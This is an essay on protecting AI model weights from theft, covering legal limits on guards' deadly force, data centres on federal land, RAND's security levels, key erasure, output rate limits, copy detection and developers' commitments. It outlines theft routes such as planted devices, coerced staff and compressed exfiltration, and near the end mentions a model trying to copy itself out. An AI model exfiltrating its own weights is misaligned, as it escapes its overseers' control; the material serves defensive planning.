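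*United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), decided by a federal appeals court in New York, is closer to a theft of weights. On his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs in 2009, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of code from the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. He downloaded the code at home and later took part of it to his new employer in Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive. The court overturned his conviction for transporting stolen goods, reasoning that code sent over the internet was not "goods" and that Goldman had never lost the use of it. The court also held that putting the code on a flash drive afterwards did not turn it into stolen goods.

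Under the court's reasoning, goods are stolen only if someone takes something tangible from the owner. An employee who copied weights to a company drive and left with it could therefore count as having stolen goods, while an employee who copied them to a personal drive would not. The company's loss would be the same apart from the price of the drive. A guard who saw either employee running away probably wouldn't know who owned the drive.

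Other laws do treat copying as theft. The federal crime of theft of trade secrets expressly includes copying, downloading and uploading, and a jury convicted the Google engineer Ding of it. The appeals court also overturned Aleynikov's conviction for that crime, because the law then covered only secrets related to products made for interstate commerce, and Goldman did not sell its trading system. Congress closed that gap in 2012. New York prosecuted Aleynikov under a state law against making a tangible copy of secret scientific material, and the state's highest court upheld that conviction in 2018.

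American courts have also disagreed about applying 18 U.S.C. 641 to information. The law makes it a crime to steal any record or "thing of value" belonging to the United States. In *United States v. Girard* (1979), an appeals court upheld convictions for trying to sell information from drug enforcement files about who was an informant. In *United States v. Tobias* (1988), another appeals court thought the law should not apply to classified information as such, but upheld the conviction because the defendant, a Navy radioman, had taken physical cards containing cryptographic codes. Those are plausibly the sort of "sensitive codes" the directive's drafters had in mind, and he had to carry the cards off a ship. In 2022 the court that decided *Girard* held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not a "thing of value" under the same law.

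Courts in other countries have also reached different answers. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student at Liverpool University obtained the proof of an exam paper, intending to read it and return it. An English court held that the confidential information in the paper was not property, so taking it was not theft.

In *Dixon v R* (2015), a security worker at a New Zealand bar had copied camera footage of the England rugby captain and tried to sell it. New Zealand's Supreme Court distinguished the digital files from the information they contained, and held that the files were property because they were identifiable, valuable and transferable. A weights file would easily pass this test. But Dixon's crime was getting property by dishonestly accessing a computer, so the court did not have to decide whether copying a file amounts to stealing it.

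A lawyer could use these cases to argue either side, but none of them decides when a guard may shoot. Courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly because a defendant should be able to tell in advance what is a crime. A directive to armed staff has a different purpose, and if its wording were too narrow, the Defense Department could add "copying" without asking Congress.

*Tennessee v. Garner*, also from 1985, comes closer, though it involved a more ordinary theft. A Memphis police officer shot a 15-year-old boy who was running away from a burglary, despite being reasonably sure that the boy was unarmed. The boy had taken ten dollars and a purse from the house, which was clearly theft. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop an escape unless they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. The directive adopts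 the same constitutional test of reasonableness, citing a later case. So even if government guards who shot someone for copying weights could prove that copying is theft, they would still have to show that the person was dangerous.

State law matters more for a private company's guards, and it varies. Texas is unusually permissive. Section 9.42 of its Penal Code allows deadly force against some thefts at night, if the person using force reasonably believes that nothing else would protect or recover the property. But the section applies only to land and "tangible, movable property". It might cover a company's portable drive, but it would not cover a file leaving over the network.

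### AI data centres on federal land

The government is now offering land on guarded sites to companies that want to build AI data centres. Most of the projects were still in bidding or lease negotiations in late 2026.

The Army is furthest ahead at two bases. At the end of March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne to develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*, put the investment at about $2 billion for each site. The developers pay to build and run the data centres, and the Army gets computing power in return for the land. The Fort Bliss data centre was due to start operating in the 2027 fiscal year and the Dugway one in 2029.

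More Army bases may get data centres. In June the Army was moving ahead with further plans after industry sent in 200 proposals in response to a call for ideas (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). In November it offered 25-year leases at nine bases, with bids due by January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army wants developers to supply their own electricity. Its solicitation rules out proposals for a data centre alone (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

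The Energy Department's planned data centres are on land with a nuclear history. In July 2026 the department announced a partnership in western Kentucky that it expected to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) identifies the site as the department's former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah. The same month, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina for an AI data centre with two gigawatts of its own generating capacity (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026).

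Not every plan has gone forward. In October 2025, the Department of Energy promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

No president appears to have publicly designated any model's weights as vital to national security. A secret designation is possible, since the directive does not require the President to publish one. Guards at these projects gain no new authority when supporters cite national security to promote them. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* accuses the administration and large technology companies of using the phrase to override local opposition.

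Being on a military base is also not enough to bring a data centre's contents under the theft clauses. Two of the nine bases on offer, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky and Tooele Army Depot in Utah, store ammunition. Guards there may use deadly force to stop someone stealing rockets from a bunker. If the same person stole a drive from a commercial data centre on the same base, the theft clauses would apply only if somebody with the authority had decided that the drive qualified.

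Weights might come under the directive indirectly. According to 李, the Army eventually wants sites that combine commercial computing with the processing of sensitive military data. Suppose the President designated one hall at Fort Bliss as a restricted area because a special access program used it. On the broad reading of the directive, guards could use deadly force to protect the program's contents, including the weights of any AI model it relied on. If the developer also ran the same model for ordinary customers in the next hall, a thief could take the copy there, which guards could not protect with deadly force.

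The Energy Department's guards would have even less authority over a tenant's weights. They have no authority to shoot over data, and they have few arrest powers that cover private property. They may enforce the law against stealing government property, 18 U.S.C. 641, only when the property belongs to the United States and is in the custody of the department or its contractors. A private developer's weights normally wouldn't meet that condition. Unless another offence they may enforce applied, a department guard at Paducah who caught someone leaving with a tenant's model would have to rely on the state's rules for a citizen's arrest, use some separate police authority, or call the police.

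## What can armed guards still do for weights?

A guard at Paducah who has no authority to shoot over a tenant's weights can still keep strangers away from the machines that hold them. RAND treats this as a basic part of protecting a model. Its scale of defences runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, with stricter physical protection at each level. Each level should stop attackers in the category with the same number.

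| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre, which has guards |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Guards admit only authorised people, and the site restricts and logs visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorised devices |
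| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | More guards and electronic surveillance, detailed logs of all access, no devices near the machines |

RAND's summaries of these levels don't mention deadly force. A defender of armed protection could answer that guards who only watch and search are of little use against armed attackers. That is a fair point about only some of the jobs guards do at a data centre, so it helps to consider each job separately.

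### Robbery of servers

RAND's example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data centre. RAND says the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars, but news reports from the time describe the victim as an employee. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*, the guard, who worked for an outside security firm, was not at his post.

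The data centre belonged to C I Host, a company that ran websites and housed other firms' servers. In October 2007 two masked men waited in a hallway for the only employee on the night shift, pistol-whipped him and held him hostage for two hours. They swiped his badge, entered his PIN and forced him to put his finger on the scanner. In a letter to customers quoted in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* (Goodin, 2007), the company said instead that the intruders cut through the walls with a power saw. Police said the intruders took at least 20 servers.

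This was at least the fourth burglary or robbery there since August 2005. In an earlier one, someone spent perhaps seven hours cutting through a wall at night, when the company had no staff in the building. Even an unarmed guard who walked down the corridor once an hour would probably have noticed.

After the 2007 robbery, the chief executive, Christopher Faulkner, dropped the security firm and hired an armed guard directly. He told ITBusiness.ca that he wasn't entirely comfortable with a loaded handgun in the data centre and didn't know whether an armed guard could have stopped the robbers. He also trained his staff to "fully cooperate" with intruders, because he didn't want anyone to die for some computers.

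The robbers seem to have wanted the hardware, but some former customers told Goodin that they had lost sensitive data in the break-ins. Encryption would have prevented that. At SL2, RAND calls for encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit strength, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try half of them. A robber who steals the disks without the key therefore gets the hardware but cannot read the weights.

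That is true only if the robber can't get the key as well. The Chicago robbers got past a fingerprint scanner by forcing an employee to use it, and they could have got a key the same way from anyone who could release one on their own. They also had two hours, long enough to copy a 2-terabyte model three times at a gigabyte per second.

Guards who faced robbers like these would not need special authority to protect weights, since men beating an employee with a pistol are an obvious threat to life. Unarmed burglars who threaten nobody and wheel a server out of the building are a harder case. If the weights on it are readable and nobody has copied them elsewhere, stopping the burglars at the gate prevents the loss, much as it would with a canister of plutonium. This may be the best case for using deadly force to protect weights. But it arises only if the developer has left the disks unencrypted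 or the key within reach, and correcting either mistake would do far less harm than shooting someone.

Guards at a data centre also can't protect equipment that hasn't arrived. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that investigators had found two trailers outside Chicago containing $1.3 million of stolen data centre equipment, including copper wire from Alabama and infrastructure equipment from Florida. New equipment doesn't normally hold weights, so thefts like these are a problem for police and insurers.

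### Planted devices

Keeping people out of a building also protects against later thefts over the network. An intruder who spends a minute alone with a computer can leave a device behind and copy the weights a month later from another country. RAND mentions one such device, a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of the computer it's plugged into.

Attackers have done this at well-protected places. RAND describes a group that posed as overnight cleaners at the London offices of the bank Sumitomo Mitsui and installed keyloggers, which record what people type. They were trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Encrypting the bank's files would not have been enough, because a keylogger can capture the password an employee types to unlock them.

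Guards can help here because the planted device is a physical object, so most of the assumptions that fail for the weights hold for the device. It is in one place, somebody had to carry it past the guards, and a search that finds it before anyone has used it prevents the theft.

It is hard to say how many thefts begin this way. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches, of which almost 12 percent had some physical element. It warns that the database may define "physical" differently, and the figure could well include lost laptops.

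Guards stop planted devices by checking badges, escorting cleaners, and searching bags and rooms. Deadly force would add very little, because the person with the device is trying to look harmless and may know almost nothing about the plan. RAND says that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals for a simple break-in with almost no risk to themselves. If guards shot the hired burglar, the organiser could hire another, and investigators would lose the one person who might help identify who was paying.

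A guard would let in sabotaged equipment that arrived with the right paperwork. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before anyone installs them. The developer therefore has to check its suppliers as well as its visitors.

### Protections inside the chips

Encrypting the disks does not protect a model while it is running, because the chips need the weights in readable form. Chip makers have tried to solve this with "confidential computing", which isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that protects the weights in the main processor, in the memory of the AI chips, and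 on the links between them. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, so a developer can check the machine remotely before sending it any weights.

If the hardware keeps the weights secret even from the company that runs the data centre, a developer who rents machines there has less reason to worry about the staff.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections. The chip maker AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the researchers had compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data while a machine was using it. SecurityWeek reported that the finding also applied to Nvidia's protections for AI chips.

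AMD said it did not plan a fix, because it had never designed the feature to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) also said such attacks remained out of scope. Researchers often exclude them too. *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on proving facts about AI models to outsiders, assumes an attacker who controls nearly all the software on the machine, but excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

These exclusions are reasonable for a chip maker, but they leave whoever runs the building to keep attackers away from the hardware. A developer who rents machines still depends on the operator's guards, locks and hiring. This is a good argument for physical security, and it gets stronger as software defences improve.

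The risk of tampering is still a weak argument for deadly force. The people best placed to tamper with a server are the technicians who service it, and the guards let them in every day. Locked cages, cameras and a rule that technicians work in pairs would make tampering much harder. If guards find a stranger with a server open, they can usually detain the person.

### Time to erase the keys

Guards at a data centre need to hold off a raid only until someone makes the weights unreadable. Guards defending plutonium have to hold out until help arrives, because they can't make the plutonium disappear.

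The quickest way to make the weights unreadable is key erasure, which means destroying the encryption key and leaving the encrypted file in place. Overwriting a 2-terabyte file at a gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so a machine can erase it almost instantly, however large the model is. Someone also has to shut the machines down, because a running model has readable weights in memory. Memory chips can keep traces of their contents briefly after the power goes off, and RAND notes that researchers have recovered keys from chips they had frozen, so the shutdown should come well before the raiders reach the room.

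The ease of copying weights causes problems elsewhere, but it helps the owner here. A developer with a second copy in another city can erase the key at the first site and lose nothing permanently, whereas destroyed plutonium can't be restored from a copy. If the alarm turns out to be false, service is interrupted for some hours while staff reload the model.

Armed forces have long had plans for destroying secrets in an emergency, but destroying them by hand can fail. In January 1968, North Korean forces attacked and captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. The crew burned papers and smashed equipment under fire, and one sailor died, but they had far too much to destroy in the time available. The North Koreans seized many documents and several cipher machines.

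In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew had the rest of the flight and a few minutes on the runway to destroy what was on board. They hit the equipment with an axe and poured coffee into it, but still left classified material behind.

Both crews had to destroy many objects one by one. With key erasure, a developer encrypts everything in advance and staff only have to erase the keys, so the guards need to delay the attackers only briefly. If staff take two minutes to confirm that a raid is real and another 30 seconds to erase the keys and cut the power, doors that hold for five minutes are enough. Once the keys are gone, the guards have no reason to keep fighting over the weights and can retreat or surrender.

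Key erasure protects only what nobody has copied yet. Destroying the local key achieves nothing if a planted device sent the weights abroad last month, or if an insider has already sold the key. The cipher machines captured with the *Pueblo* were of limited use without their keys, but John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was selling keys to the Soviet Union at around that time.

Raiders who know about the plan will also try to prevent it, perhaps by seizing the staff first or cutting the line that carries the erase order. A developer can set the machines to erase their keys whenever they lose contact with headquarters, but then an ordinary network fault would take the model offline. How sensitive the trigger should be depends on how much the developer fears a raid.

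Guards probably don't need any authority to kill beyond the rules on defending life in order to delay intruders for a few minutes. Those rules generally already allow them to shoot at armed raiders, which they may well have to do. In 1988, for example, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff thought that visibly armed intruders who ignored warnings were enough of a threat to justify deadly force. Against unarmed intruders, a steel door should be enough.

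### Sabotage and occupation

Someone who burns down or occupies a data centre deprives the owner of it. The building and the chips are in one place, the attack is easy to notice, and stopping the attacker saves whatever is still undamaged. The reasoning behind armed protection of physical property therefore applies quite well. The Defense Department's directive already allows deadly force against sabotage of critical infrastructure designated by the President, and designating a data centre would be a small extension.

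According to RAND, Myanmar's military ordered armed soldiers to break into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup, and the soldiers held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. A few guards with pistols could not have changed the outcome and might have got the employees killed. If a developer's weights had been in one of those buildings, the useful response would have been to erase the encryption keys before the soldiers reached the machines.

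In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. The Nation (Thailand), citing Reuters, reported that this was the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that putting out the fires caused water damage (Fortune, 2026).

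Six months later, Amazon said it could not restart one site in the Emirates or several in Bahrain (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). In the Emirates, the unrecoverable data was in one of three zones, and Amazon described it as hosted "exclusively" there (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers who had kept another copy elsewhere still had their data.

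Keeping several copies of the weights makes them easier to steal but harder to destroy, because a thief needs to reach only one copy while a saboteur has to destroy them all. A developer hit by sabotage would therefore mostly lose chips, buildings and months of service. Those losses are expensive, but whether they endanger anyone depends on what the machines were doing. Armed protection is much easier to justify for a data centre that handles emergency calls than for one that generates advertisements, and the reason has nothing to do with keeping weights secret.

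More attacks may follow. On December 2, Warwick (2026), in *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers, disgruntled US residents send addresses*, reported that Iran's security chief had threatened to strike AI data centres if the war resumed. Some Americans replied by suggesting sites in Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Louisiana. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, argues that policymakers need to consider protecting the buildings on which so much of daily life depends. Guards at the gate can't do much against drones, though, so this would mean air defences and spare capacity elsewhere.

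Guards are better suited to stopping a person with a bomb, if that person comes to the site. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted on Arson and Weapons Charges in SRP Substation Bombing* (2026) reports an explosion at an electricity substation near a data centre in Arizona. Prosecutors say the bomb went off while a man was placing it, burning him and causing nearly $148,000 of damage. He has pleaded not guilty, and the data centre may not have been the target. But a data centre's power often comes from equipment outside its fence, where its guards don't patrol.

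If a saboteur brings explosives or petrol into a building where people work, the clear threat to life already justifies deadly force. Guards would need extra authority only for an attack on an empty building. A developer could reasonably argue for that authority if the machines were important enough, but the argument would be about protecting infrastructure and would apply equally to a power station.

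### Threats against staff

The Chicago robbers used an employee to open a door. A more ambitious group could force one to release a key or approve a copy of the weights. Guards can help if the threat happens in front of them, and they can use deadly force if necessary to save the employee's life, regardless of what is on the servers.

Most threats against employees would probably happen away from the guarded site. RAND notes that a petty criminal could learn an employee's address and threaten violence, and that attackers can also put pressure on friends and relatives. It cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A guard at the door would not notice that an employee had been threatened, just as he would not notice that one had been bribed.

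Faulkner's instruction to cooperate suggests a better protection, which is to make sure no employee can release the weights alone. Employees can then cooperate fully without giving the weights away, and attackers who know this have less reason to threaten anyone. If a release needs approval from two people in different cities, attackers have to coerce both at once.

### Where deterred attackers go

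Deterrence is the most general argument for armed guards. RAND says an organisation might hesitate to send armed people because it won't want them arrested. They also need training and resources, so investigators can often connect them with the organisation. Armed guards increase both risks for the attacker.

An attacker who gives up on a raid may still want the weights. John Watters, a security consultant whom ITBusiness.ca interviewed about the Chicago robbery, said that "the good adversary attacks your weak link". Suppose that a raid would succeed with probability *v*, that the best quiet method would succeed with probability *q*, and that the attacker picks whichever is more likely to work. If guards reduce the raid's chance to *v*′, the chance of losing the weights falls by

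max(*v*, *q*) − max(*v*′, *q*)

If guards cut a raid's chance of success from 70 percent to 20 percent, how much that would protect the weights depends on how well the developer has defended everything else.

| Chance that the best quiet method works | Chance of theft without the guards | Chance of theft with the guards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |

In the first row the guards make no difference, because the attacker would not have attempted a raid anyway. In the last row they prevent more than half of the thefts. In the middle row they lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points, but the attacker turns to quiet theft instead of a raid. The developer would have known about a raid at once, but it may never learn of a quiet theft, and then it could not warn anyone or prepare for what the thief might do with the model. Some developers might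 reasonably prefer the higher risk of a theft they could detect, although a raid would endanger the night staff in the building.

The formula overstates how easily attackers switch methods. A gang that is good at robbery may know nothing about hacking, and a state may bribe an employee even where there are no guards. Some attackers deterred by guards will give up. Guards also add a small risk, since each one is another person with access to the building whom an attacker could bribe.

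Allowing guards to kill to protect the weights themselves probably adds little to this deterrence. People planning an armed raid already expect the guards to shoot back. The extra permission would apply to intruders who threaten nobody, most of whom expect to go unnoticed. A higher chance of being caught would deter them more than a harsher response, and a developer can raise that chance with more patrols, better cameras and thorough searches.

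## What should a weight-security plan do differently?

A weight-security plan should put preventing copying ahead of protecting the building. Almost every theft of weights involves copying them, whether the thief is a hacker abroad, a bribed engineer or a gang with a hostage, but few thefts require anyone to break into a building. A developer that can afford either ten more guards or a device that limits how much data leaves its servers should therefore usually buy the device first. The building still needs protection, because a raid becomes more attractive as the developer gets better at protecting the weights on its network.

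An appendix to RAND's 2024 study describes most of the measures such a plan needs. RAND sorted them by security level. Sorting them by the assumption each one helps make true is also useful, because it shows how closely a developer can make weights resemble an object in a vault.

### Keeping fewer copies

Guards can protect the weights only if the developer knows where they are. RAND says that at SL2, weights should be on servers and never on laptops, and the developer should either block stray copies on its network or search for them regularly. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed locations. At most 20 people can make another copy, and each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

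At SL4 the developer must also physically separate each copy of the weights from the outside world. The protected area may be a single machine or a whole data centre, but it has only a few connections to the outside, and the developer controls each one. RAND suspected that ordinary cloud services could not provide this.

A company that sells access to its model has good reason to keep the weights in many places. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on an online forum, argues that the weights of Anthropic's Claude models go to a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Its evidence is where those companies offer Claude to customers, which doesn't establish how many buildings hold the weights or how well anyone protects them. But a company probably couldn't serve customers in so many regions from two or three rooms.

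One compromise is to serve less dangerous models from ordinary data centres and keep the most dangerous ones in a few well-protected buildings. Customers would then get slower or more limited access to the best models.

### Using the weights without reading them

Most people who work with a model need its answers but not its weights. RAND therefore recommends at SL3 that even authorised staff use the weights only through an interface (software that passes requests to the model) that makes copying difficult. This partly restores the removal assumption, since staff can no longer easily take the file with them.

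The security team could let people use the weights only through functions it has reviewed. Customers already work this way, sending text and getting text back. Researchers who are training the model further need more than text, but the system can give them the results of a calculation without showing them the weights. The team has to review each function carefully, because a function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but an engineer could copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

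Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they like on a machine that limits how much output they can take away. Those who need complete freedom could work in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. Anyone stealing weights from that room has to carry them through the door, so a guard who searches people there protects the weights much as one would protect plutonium. RAND warns that it may become harder over time to check people for digital devices.

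SL4 also bans phones, laptops and drives from the area around the machines. Staff take the cameras, speakers and wireless parts out of the machines, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Open ports let the Los Alamos contractor's employee copy classified files to a flash drive.

These restrictions would slow research down. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet the SL3 conditions. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

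### Noticing a copy

An inventory can't reveal that someone has copied a file, so the developer has to detect the act of copying. At SL2 the system records every access to the weights in a log that nobody can edit. SL3 adds automatic alarms for signs such as a jump in outgoing data, unusually long connections, or large amounts of output that isn't readable text. At SL4 the system sends the log over a one-way hardware link to a separate network, so an intruder who controls the main system can't erase it.

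A log is useful only if someone reads it, and nobody did for years in Wen Ho Lee's case. Under RAND's SL3, people therefore also regularly examine a sample of the traffic.

RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to access, and setting an alarm to sound if anyone does. Many of the experts thought such decoys were ineffective, presumably because a capable intruder would recognise them.

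A developer can test its alarms by trying to steal from itself. At SL4, software inside the protected area continually tries to send a copy of itself to the internet, and a team of people looks for ways to smuggle information out. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well developers protect their weights, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

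### Slowing the copy down

An output rate limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given period, so it delays a thief much as a vault door does. Without a limit, a thief with a fast connection can copy a trillion-parameter model in minutes.

RAND gives examples of limits on outgoing data. At SL3, a server might send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or up to 50 researchers might each get a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte. At SL4, hardware limits the total data leaving over all connections each year to a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5 percent. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form, including on drives and paper.

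RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take the 4-bit version of a model, and then to add a large safety margin, because the thief might, for example, need only part of the model or find a better way to shrink it. For a trillion parameters, the 4-bit version is 0.5 terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression could cut the time needed to steal weights over a network from months to days. The right-hand column below therefore assumes that a tenth of the 4-bit version is enough.

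| Limit | Time to take 0.5 terabytes | Time to take a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 143 years | 14 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one account | 42 years | 4 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, 50 accounts | 10 months | 1 month |
| 5 percent of 0.5 terabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 10 months | 1 month |

For the first row, transferring 0.5 terabytes at 400 kilobytes per hour would take 1.25 million hours, or about 143 years. RAND describes this limit as roughly 100 bits per second, but it is about 110 *bytes* per second, or nearly 900 bits per second.

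The developer needs a limit on total output as well as on each researcher's account. Someone who steals one researcher's password would need decades to take the file. But an intruder who takes over the system that manages the accounts could use all 50 allowances and finish in ten months, or in one month if a tenth of the file is enough. RAND also says total output should stay below something like 1 percent of the weights' size a year, while fifty full allowances would come to 120 percent of the 4-bit file a year.

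The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 one for a model of this size, but SL5 keeps the SL4 controls and also requires several people to review anything that leaves the isolated network. The 50-gigabyte limit is a last line of defence in case the reviewers miss something.

A slow copy gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the defender has a probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance that it goes unnoticed for *T* days is

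(1 − *p*)ᵀ

Suppose the alarms are poor and *p* is only 1 percent. A theft that takes a month has a 74 percent chance of going unnoticed. That chance falls to about 5 percent for a theft that takes ten months, and to less than one in a thousand for one that takes two years. The real odds are probably worse for the defender, because days are not independent. An intruder who evades the alarms on the first day may still be evading them two years later.

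If someone notices the theft, a technician can cut the connection before the thief has a usable copy. The rate limit then makes it possible to interrupt the theft, as deadly-force rules assume, without using guards.

Requiring several approvals slows a thief in a similar way. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to security-related code. SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface's code and approving it. Without the wait, an intruder who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change that exposed the weights and approve it the same night.

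RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about rate limits. Some thought rate limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate users. Others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

The two sides may disagree partly because they had different kinds of systems in mind. Suppose a public chatbot sends out a million answers a day, each about 2 kilobytes long, for a total of 2 gigabytes. A yearly limit of 25 gigabytes, which is 5 percent of a 0.5-terabyte file, would run out in less than two weeks. The developer could spread the service over more sites, each with its own limit, but an intruder who controlled 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have all of it within a year. Thirty researchers testing an unreleased model could stay within the limit much more easily. Each would get about 2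 megabytes a day, enough for several hundred pages of text but not for many images or large data files.

### After a loss

No measure makes stolen weights fully recoverable, so a plan also needs steps for after a theft. RAND calls such planning important but leaves it outside the scope of its study.

After a theft, the developer first has to find out what was taken and how, which requires logs that the intruder couldn't alter. It should close the route the thief used, even if only part of the file was taken. RAND's SL2 already includes reporting confirmed or suspected severe breaches to law enforcement. Deciding in advance who will make that report and who will tell the public helps, because a company whose most valuable asset has just been stolen has strong reasons to stay quiet.

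Brown and colleagues compared three defences and thought watermarking the weights was the most promising, because it was cheap and fairly hard to remove. But a watermark only helps the developer recognise a copy that turns up, so it helps little if a foreign intelligence service runs the model in secret.

After a theft, the developer still has the original model and may have more computing power than the thief. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can run it on widely used programs and give their makers a chance to repair the flaws before the thief exploits them. These repairs would reduce the harm from hacking, but many computers would go without them for months, as the WannaCry attack showed. This approach would do much less against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because there is no comparable repair for the human body.

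### Where armed guards come in

RAND's physical measures get stricter alongside its measures against copying. The table lists some of both from the appendix.

| Level | Keeping people away from the machines | Keeping the weights from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Guards admit only authorised people; the site logs visitors | Weights only on servers; a record of every access |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from public areas; sweeps for intruders about hourly and for devices about monthly | A few central stores; restricted interfaces; several approvals for each copy |
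| SL4 | No one person, or pair of people, can reach the machines without further approval; no digital devices nearby | Hardware limits on all outgoing data |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone; rigorous inspections of equipment, perhaps weekly | An isolated network, or special hardware that can't output the weights |

The appendix recommends armed guards for the weights only at SL5, and it doesn't cover when they may shoot. At SL3, a second locked door can replace a guard. At SL5, senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material also get their own protection, such as bodyguards, which could help against threats made away from the site.

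This order partly supports defending against copying first. RAND generally introduced a defence against a method of attack at the lowest level where the matching attackers had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with it. By that rule, some defence against armed break-ins belongs at SL4, where RAND asks for more guards but doesn't specify that they carry guns. Armed guards therefore come later because the experts thought only very capable attackers would attempt a raid. This doesn't mean they thought armed guards useless.

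RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. Armed guards alone can't be such a layer, because they can't stop someone from sending a copy out over the network.

### What developers are doing

Leading developers have published security commitments but usually give few details of the measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 review by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted 12 companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies explain how each company will test its models for severe risks and reduce those risks, partly through information security.

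Some measures the companies have announced match RAND's measures against copying. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to its weights and had begun limiting outgoing data from the systems that held them. That year Google DeepMind's safety framework used RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, called for stronger security controls as models became more capable.

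Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, provides for regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review. The company can redact the reports before publishing them. Redacting details that would help a thief is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little way to tell which of RAND's levels Anthropic has reached.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the ways to block harmful actions by the company's own models. A limit on outgoing data works the same way whether the thief is a person or a model trying to copy itself.

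In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

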